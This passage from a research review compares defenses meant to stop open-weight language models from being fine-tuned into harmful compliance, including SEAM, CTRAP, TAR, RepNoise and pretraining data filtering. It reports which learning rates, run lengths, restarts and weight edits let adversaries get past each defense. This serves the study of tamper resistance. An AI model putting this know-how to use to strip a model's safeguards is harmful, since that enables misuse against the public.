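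The same thing happens in an undefended model wherever the benign loss curves upward, yet those models lose little ability during harmful fine-tuning. SEAM must therefore do something more, such as steepening the benign loss along the harmful route, lengthening that route, or keeping the benign gradient from becoming tiny. The third effect is plausible because SEAM measures the cosine on small batches. If the average benign gradient were nearly zero, noise would make it point in a different direction on each batch, so it can consistently oppose the harmful gradient only if its average is large enough to stand out from that noise.

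The published measurements do not show which of these explanations is correct. Wang and colleagues plotted gradients from several layers along only the second and third principal components, leaving out the one along which the gradients vary most. The harmful and benign gradients pointed in opposing directions in that plot, but the full gradients could still be closely aligned. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite second coordinates but a cosine of 0.98. The researchers also tracked the cosine during defensive training, where it fell sharply, but they did not track it during the adversary's run.

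### SEAM's results

The main test used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The general score is the average over four multiple-choice tests, where guessing scores roughly 25. Before any harmful fine-tuning, SEAM lowered this score from 51.6 to 50.8. The harmfulness score, a classifier's rating from 0 to 100, stayed at 5.0. The adversary then trained the model on 1,000 harmful answers for 250 steps of AdamW. The figures are averages over 20 random seeds.

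| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, undefended | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3 | 2.6 | 51.7 | 47.9 |
| 0.00005 | 77.5 | 3.1 | 50.6 | 42.7 |
| 0.00008 | 80.4 | 5.5 | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| 0.0001 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
| 0.0002 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 26.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.00005, the SEAM model's sample answers are still fluent refusals. At 0.0001, they are strings of disconnected short words. The model therefore seems to keep refusing under mild attacks and to collapse under strong ones.

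Smaller steps delay the collapse but don't prevent it. With Adam, the learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far each weight can move. In three runs where this product was 0.0125, the general scores were similar, at 42.7 after 250 steps, 40.5 after 2,500 and 39.2 after 12,500. When the product was 0.05, runs of 250 and 50,000 steps both ended near chance. The damage appears to depend on how far the weights move, as expected from the curvature argument. Divergence from overshooting should have disappeared in the 50,000-step run, where the learning rate was 200 times lower.

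The outcome depends heavily on β, the weight on the cosine term. With β = 0.0001, a run at a learning rate of 0.0001 ended with a harmfulness score of 67.5 and a general score of 47.3, not far from the undefended model. With β = 0.001, the scores were 0.0 and 25.1. This is good evidence that the cosine term causes the collapse, though the mechanism is uncertain.

The results were less consistent on four newer models. SEAM lowered their general ability by 0.8 to 6.3 points before fine-tuning, with the largest drop on Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell shows harmfulness, then the general score.

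| Model with SEAM | Before fine-tuning | Rate 0.00005 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 / 59.3 | 7.9 / 51.3 | 52.5 / 25.7 | 0.0 / 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2 / 63.3 | 9.6 / 50.6 | 0.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 22.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0 / 51.0 | 7.2 / 47.2 | 17.5 / 40.4 | 0.0 / 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 / 55.2 | 12.6 / 35.5 | 16.0 / 26.6 | 0.0 / 26.0 |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its general score exceeds 30. They report that no attack in their main set compromised Llama-2. The adversary did compromise Llama-3.2-3B at a learning rate of 0.0001 and Llama-3.1-8B at 0.00005, though harmfulness stayed far below the 77 to 78 that the undefended models reached. The adversary also compromised Llama-2 when using categories of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. At the lowest learning rate, Llama-2's harmfulness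 was 11.7 and its general score was nearly intact at 49.7.

The trap also depends on the adversary using gradients. A technique that edits the weights directly succeeded almost every time, with or without SEAM. Additional training on 500 more varied refusals cut the technique's success rate to 36%.

### CTRAP's collapse loss

CTRAP, short for collapse trap, is a defense for fine-tuning services. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-2-7B models defended by unlearning methods, including RepNoise, became about as harmful as an undefended model after roughly 400 steps. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which unlearning leaves intact. *Token Buncher* (2025), which addresses harmful reinforcement learning, describes CTRAP as globally degrading the model's core language abilities in response to harmful fine-tuning.

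The defender first chooses a fixed token e, here the word "error". For a general prompt x with an ordinary answer y, the collapse loss is

ℓ_collapse = −(1/|y|) Σₜ ln p(e | x, y₍<t₎)

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position t. The loss is low when the model predicts "error" at every position, whatever came before. CTRAP then minimizes

ℓ_align(θ) + λ·ℓ_collapse(θ − αg_h)

with λ and α both at 0.1. The first term trains the released weights to refuse harmful requests and hold ordinary conversations. The second takes one simulated harmful step and trains the resulting weights to answer "error". The same 5,000 conversations appear in both terms, so the model has to respond normally at one set of weights and uselessly at another set nearby.

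If g_c is the gradient of the collapse loss, then to first order

ℓ_collapse(θ − αg_h) ≈ ℓ_collapse(θ) − α g_c·g_h

A normal model starts with a high collapse loss, so the loss can be low after the step only if g_c and g_h have a large positive dot product. Learning harmful answers then also teaches the model to say "error". The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients, unlike SEAM's cosine. g_c is not close to zero at release, because a normal model gives "error" almost no probability.

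This also suggests how the trap can stay hidden. Suppose the probability of "error" rises while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities:

| Probability of "error" | Collapse loss | Increase in ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The collapse loss can halve before the ordinary loss changes noticeably. After that, the same kind of update quickly ruins the model. But CTRAP trains for only one simulated step, so its objective doesn't guarantee that a real run will keep moving in that direction.

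Yi and colleagues tracked the harmful loss and the collapse loss during later fine-tuning. On purely harmful data, the harmful loss fell and the collapse loss changed sharply. On a mixture of harmful and benign data, both moved in the same directions but more slowly, and on benign data both stayed stable. Yi and colleagues write that the collapse loss rises when the trap activates, but by their formula it should fall, so the plots may use the opposite sign. In the sample answers, the model produces a few ordinary words and then repeats "error", as intended.

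### CTRAP's results

Yi and colleagues use the same harmful score as the Vaccine and Booster papers and give the moderation model both the question and the answer. The table compares CTRAP with ordinary alignment after fine-tuning on either 500 harmful examples or sentiment data (SST-2) with 25% harmful examples.

| Model | All harmful, ordinary | All harmful, CTRAP | 25% harmful, ordinary | 25% harmful, CTRAP |
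|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.5% | 11.3% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.6% | 30.7% | 30.2% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 36.7% | 1.6% | 21.8% | 0.9% |

The trap worked least well on Llama-2, whose score rose from 2.7% with 300 harmful examples to 12.8% with 400 and 30.7% with 500. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, so either could have caused the rise. When the moderation model was given only the answers, it still flagged 23.0% of them at 500 examples, so many must have been readable and harmful, and the trap had not disabled the model.

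These tests also support the earlier explanation of Booster. It makes harmful gradients small, but their size should matter less when the whole dataset is harmful and AdamW rescales them. On Llama-2, Booster's harmful score was 3.9% for the 25% mixture but 68.4% for purely harmful data, which was worse than ordinary alignment.

The evidence for collapse is the loss curves, the sample answers and the low harmful scores, since Yi and colleagues do not report general-ability scores before and after harmful fine-tuning. After benign fine-tuning, average accuracy across the three models was 93.7% with CTRAP and 93.0% without it on SST-2, 84.9% and 85.6% on news topics, and 40.7% in both cases on school mathematics. Alignment took 2.8 times as long with CTRAP as without it, but later fine-tuning took no extra time.

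### Does a collapsed model count as a success?

Zloczower and colleagues define the adversary's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and remains capable. By that definition, an attack that ruins the model has failed. To show that the model is ruined, the defender has to measure harmfulness and general ability at the same checkpoint. The harmfulness score alone can mislead in either direction. A broken model may score zero because its output is unintelligible, and the SEAM version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.5 while its general ability was at chance.

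An adversary who has downloaded the weights can also respond to a collapse by starting again from the original copy, with other settings or fewer training steps. They don't need to repair the collapsed model, which appears to be difficult. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed Llama-2 with 10,000 examples over 50 epochs, its general score never rose above 25.8. Because the adversary can retry, the defense holds only if no run within their resources produces a checkpoint that is both harmful and capable. The two Llama-3 results above suggest that such checkpoints can exist between the settings where SEAM resists harmful fine-tuning and those where the model collapses.

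### Users with partly harmful data

A user whose data is only partly harmful is better protected from collapse than an adversary, because the benign examples pull the weights back. If a share p of the data is harmful and the rest resembles the defender's benign data, one step changes the benign loss by about

−η[p g_b·g_h + (1 − p)‖g_b‖²]

If the benign gradient has length 2, the harmful gradient has length 5, and their cosine is −0.9, the benign loss rises only when p exceeds 31%. The threshold drops to about 4% if ‖g_b‖ shrinks to 0.2, as it may late in training. But when the benign loss starts to rise, its gradient grows again and resists further damage, unless the training data is purely harmful and so doesn't contribute a benign gradient.

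SEAM's results fit this. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00005 on general instructions with 20% harmful examples, the model's general score was 50.8, compared with 51.5 when none were harmful. With the harmful examples included, its harmfulness was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model. The general score hardly fell, though Wang and colleagues call this a graceful decline in utility. They did not report this test at the higher learning rates where SEAM collapses. A hospital fine-tuning on clean data would probably notice little difference, since fine-tuning on medical exam questions gave 51.8% accuracy with SEAM and 51.2% without.

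Damage to the user's own task is harder to judge for CTRAP. Its loss curves show the trap activating on mixed data, but the paper doesn't report task accuracy for those mixtures. A harmful score of 3.3% could come from a working sentiment classifier that still refuses harmful requests, or from one that has begun to answer "error". The difference matters most to a user who included the harmful examples by accident. A provider could easily detect repeated "error" answers and restart from the aligned model, but the customer's job would fail again unless someone found and removed the harmful examples.

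## How long the obstruction lasts in comparative tests

Developers tested each defense on their own choice of models, data and stopping points, so their results don't show which obstruction lasts longest. A comparative test puts several defended models through the same fine-tuning, ideally alongside an undefended one. If a defense only delays learning, the defended model's performance on the restricted task rises later than the undefended model's but reaches the same level. If the defense imposes a lower ceiling, performance levels off below the undefended model's. If the model collapses, its general ability falls during the run.

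In a short run, a defense that only delays fine-tuning looks the same as one that limits what fine-tuning can achieve. Zloczower and colleagues borrow a check from research on inputs designed to fool a model, where a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommended doubling the number of attack steps and confirming that the success rate does not rise. Longer tests matter because most adversaries who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

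### An early warning about narrow tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues, including Henderson, the MLAC paper's first author, published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in 2024. According to Zloczower and colleagues, they re-tested RepNoise and TAR and found that an ordinary change, such as a different random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or dataset, could overturn the original conclusions. Later comparisons have the same problem.

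In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) tested three defenses on three models. They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs on ordinary tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded afterward, averaged over three tasks.

| Model | Ordinary alignment | RepNoise | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.8% | 36.3% | 25.7% | 3.5% |
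| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.5% | 21.6% | 14.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7% | 38.8% | 20.8% | 31.3% |

Booster is by far the best defense on Llama-2 and the worst on Qwen2.5. Its developers measured a harmful score of 1.6% on another Qwen model, so the failure may come from the settings rather than the model family. Jiang and Pan aligned Llama-2 for 20 epochs but the other two models for only 5 and 3. Even on Llama-2, Booster's score rose from 3.5% to 63.6% when the harmful requests used a format absent from the defense's training.

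### Steps to a fixed score

The most direct comparison of delays is in the paper that introduced SpecDef, a method that raises curvature without changing the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Llama-3.1-8B with five learning rates and three random seeds, stopping when a model scored above 60% on the WMDP biology questions or after 510 steps. The table includes two unlearning methods, ELM and GradDiff, for comparison, and shows the final score where a model missed the target.

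| Model | Starting score | Lowest rate | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | missed (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | missed (44.4%) | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | missed (30.7%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the four higher rates, TAR took 3.3 to 6.6 times as many steps as the undefended model, and RepNoise took 1.3 to 3.3 times as many. These ratios are rough because the researchers seem to have checked the score only every ten steps.

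The delays are hard to interpret because the models started from different scores. To reach the target, the undefended model had to gain about 12 points, while TAR had to gain 31. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that this could in theory distort the comparison, but reply that all the earlier defenses eventually reached the target. That shows the obstruction ends, but not how much of the delay came from the obstruction rather than the lower starting score.

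Dividing each model's gain by its number of steps gives a rough measure of how fast it learned. At the second-lowest learning rate, RepNoise gained 0.76 points per step, the undefended model 0.56 and TAR 0.25. The order was the same at the next two rates. RepNoise's delay may therefore come mostly from its lower starting score. ELM, which started lower still, took about as long at the four higher rates. TAR seems to have slowed learning. This assumes that every point is equally hard to gain, which may not be true.

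At the lowest learning rate, 510 steps raised TAR's score by only 1.7 points, but the results at the other rates suggest a long plateau rather than a ceiling. At the three middle rates, the number of steps TAR lasted times the learning rate is nearly constant, as if the weights had to travel a fixed distance before the knowledge returned. At the lowest rate, that distance would take a little over 600 steps, more than the test allowed. The pattern breaks down at the highest rate, where TAR lasted about three times as long as it predicts. It also fails for RepNoise, which should have reached the target at the lowest rate but did not.

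The averages can hide large differences between seeds. GradDiff averaged 223 steps with a standard deviation of 248, which fits one seed that used all 510 steps and two that needed about 80. A test with a single seed could have made GradDiff look much stronger than TAR or weaker than it.

Rosati and colleagues were promoting a rival method, SpecDef, which is a reason for caution about the TAR result. This is less of a concern for the RepNoise result, because four of them had also helped develop RepNoise. SpecDef made the model diverge within ten steps at every learning rate, which they count as a success, although they also prove that an informed adversary can undo such a defense with resources that grow linearly with model size.

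### Continued training on harmful data

Rosati and colleagues stopped each run once the model reached the target, but Zloczower and colleagues kept training, which shows more of how harmfulness changes over a run. They applied six defenses to four chat models and fine-tuned each at three learning rates, for 72 defended runs. Every run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a model that rates answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for a harmful request. They also measured general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

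The six defenses were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, VAA, SDD and an unlearning method that searches for model weights in a flat region of the loss. VAA emphasizes the safety examples that harmful fine-tuning erases most easily. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text.

Harmfulness was higher after fine-tuning than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. In most runs, it rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended up almost as harmful as the undefended one, scoring between 0.515 and 0.527 compared with 0.528.

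Other runs had different shapes. All four examples in the table used the highest learning rate.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at end | General ability at release | General ability at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | at most 0.069 | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

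With Vaccine, the adversary ended up with a model more harmful and more capable than the released one. Fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage from the defensive training.

CTRAP is designed to make the model collapse, but on Zephyr general ability fell by only about 7 points, while harmfulness rose almost to the level of an undefended Llama-3.1. The CTRAP paper did not report general ability after harmful fine-tuning, so this run partly fills that gap. VAA, which isn't designed to cause collapse, produced the clearest one in the table, with general ability on Qwen3 falling to roughly chance level.

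VAA on Zephyr is the best candidate for a lower ceiling on harmfulness, which never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the released model scored only 0.425 on general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. Zloczower and colleagues note that a longer run might still break the defense.

The researchers explain the overall pattern by noting that every defense trains against something limited, such as a small perturbation or a short simulated run. Nothing maintains the protection after release, so it can disappear once fine-tuning has moved the weights far enough.

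The explanation fits the earlier finding that longer simulated runs made the resistance of MLAC and TAR last longer. The new experiments do not test it directly, because the researchers did not measure how far the weights moved or whether the protected property disappeared before harmfulness rose. They also did not test any defense that works as RepNoise does, by removing harmful information from the activations.

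All 72 runs became more harmful, but the smallest increase was 0.022, so the count includes runs in which the defense largely held. Each run used one random seed, and all used the same dataset. The learning rate fell toward zero by the end, so a curve that flattens there has not necessarily reached a ceiling. Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP were designed for fine-tuning services, where harmful examples are often a minority, but this test used only harmful examples.

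### One hundred epochs of mixed data

Jiang and Pan ran a longer test that more closely resembled the use of a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on news classification, with harmful examples in a format that the defenses had not been trained on. With 1,000 examples and 10 per update, 100 epochs is about 10,000 updates. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Training before release | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
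|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 41.4% | 66.6% | 74.3% |
| RepNoise | 64.6% | 67.6% | 69.7% |
| Vaccine | 53.7% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Booster | 59.4% | 67.6% | 71.2% |

After 20 epochs, all three defended models were more harmful than the ordinarily aligned one. By 100 epochs they were only 3 to 5 points less harmful. Accuracy on the news task was between 79% and 84% at the end, so the models had not collapsed.

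RepNoise has the flattest curve, rising by only 5 points between 20 and 100 epochs, but most of the damage had happened before the first measurement, so the flat curve isn't evidence that the obstruction lasts. After 20 epochs, fine-tuning had brought a model with no additional safety training to 67.8%. Measurements at 1, 2 and 5 epochs would have shown whether RepNoise delayed the rise at all.

Jiang and Pan were also promoting their own method, which stayed between 2.0% and 2.4%. It trains the model to judge whether a request or a half-finished answer is harmful, and the provider stops the answer if the model judges either to be harmful. Because the provider has to run this check, the result applies to hosted models, not to weights an adversary has downloaded.

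### The adversary's best result

*TamperBench* searches for the most harmful model an adversary can produce, rather than measuring how long resistance lasts. Henderson and colleagues similarly judged a block by the adversary's best recipe. The benchmark covers 21 open models and nine kinds of tampering, most of which involve fine-tuning. For each combination, an automated search tries 40 configurations and keeps the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those that reduce general ability by no more than 10%.

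Without this limit, the search can choose a collapsed model. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models reached a harmfulness above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by their original developers. TAR did best, lowering the highest harmfulness from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76. But the released TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before tampering, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so a tampered TAR model could qualify with very little general ability.

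The researchers themselves then applied seven defenses to three models. On the two models that already followed instructions, the versions defended with Booster, SDD and two other methods ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness. T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the two Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to below 0.10, yet average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These tests cover only refusals, which TAR had never protected well, so they don't measure how well it keeps a model from relearning restricted knowledge.

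Some defenses worked against a much weaker adversary, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Once tuned against this adversary, Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but on Llama-3-8B harmfulness was still 0.41. Against the full-strength adversary, every defense in this experiment, tuned or untuned, ended with harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

A defense that passes its developers' test may therefore work as designed, but only against an adversary as strong as the one in that test. TamperBench cites a review by Casper and colleagues that found a similar gap across the field. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best result independent testers have confirmed is several hundred steps.

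### A model that never learned the material

A useful reference point is a model that has good general ability but was never trained on the restricted material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) built such models by removing text about hazardous biology from the pretraining data, and trained an unfiltered model for comparison. The strictest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The paper found no loss of unrelated abilities.

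*Deep Ignorance* reports that models pretrained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text for the whole run of about 10,000 steps. That is more than ten times as long as the best defenses applied after pretraining lasted.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a finished model's processing of restricted text, quickly stopped working. Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the model much hazardous biology, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights, behind an obstruction that almost any training could disturb. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, because those models had no such knowledge to uncover.

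Rosati and colleagues got a much less impressive result when they tested the strictly filtered model. At the second-highest learning rate, it finished at 47.6%, short of the 60% target, but at the highest rate it reached the target in 126 steps. At that same rate, TAR took 66 steps and the undefended Llama model took 10. The base models differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

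The two groups also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard WMDP biology questions, so they used harder versions where such tricks help less. They had stopped pretraining once their unfiltered model reached about 50% on the standard test. If Rosati and colleagues used comparable questions, the filtered model passed the unfiltered one within 126 steps. Some of that improvement could come from learning how to answer the test rather than learning biology.

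Glarou and Jaggi's test on medical text and the October 2026 study of rescaled weights also suggest that filtering is less durable than the 10,000-step result implies.

Filtering also has limits that more pretraining would not remove. A filtered model can still use restricted information in its prompt. Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. Most of the defenses in the continued-training study and TamperBench protect refusals, so filtering could not simply replace them.

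### What a delay is worth

The delays in the step-count table add very little computing time, so they barely support the argument that slowing an attacker is useful even when resistance eventually ends. The 10,000-step runs in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly six seconds per step. At that pace, the 46 to 96 extra steps that TAR added at the four higher rates would take about 5 to 10 minutes. O'Brien and colleagues concede that even 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run 100 can run a few thousand more for little extra money.

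O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real bottleneck. The team that created the WMDP questions and training texts reported spending over $200,000 on them, even though the material is deliberately fairly harmless. An adversary who needs accurate dangerous material might have to pay experts to write it. This argument is strongest for filtered models, which have to learn the restricted material from the adversary's data. It is weaker for defenses that leave the knowledge in the weights, because a small or loosely related dataset may be enough to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues add that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

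Rosati and colleagues expect methods that only slow training to provide limited security against motivated adversaries, but they say slower training can still prevent accidents and reduce a developer's liability when nobody is trying to break the safeguard. One result from *TamperBench* supports this distinction. CRL, a refinement of circuit breaking, made no difference to average harmfulness when the adversary was malicious, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.26 when the fine-tuning data was harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes on discharge notes could benefit from a defense that would not stop a determined adversary.

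Harder training might still produce a more durable defense, since none of these comparisons tested a defense that had simulated fine-tuning runs as long and varied as the ones that defeated it. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step, while the continued-training study ran for 3,375 steps. PATCHER's longer simulations improved refusals, but that result comes from its developers' own test. Longer simulations may still not be enough because, as Zloczower and colleagues point out, the adversary chooses the length of the real run after the model is released.
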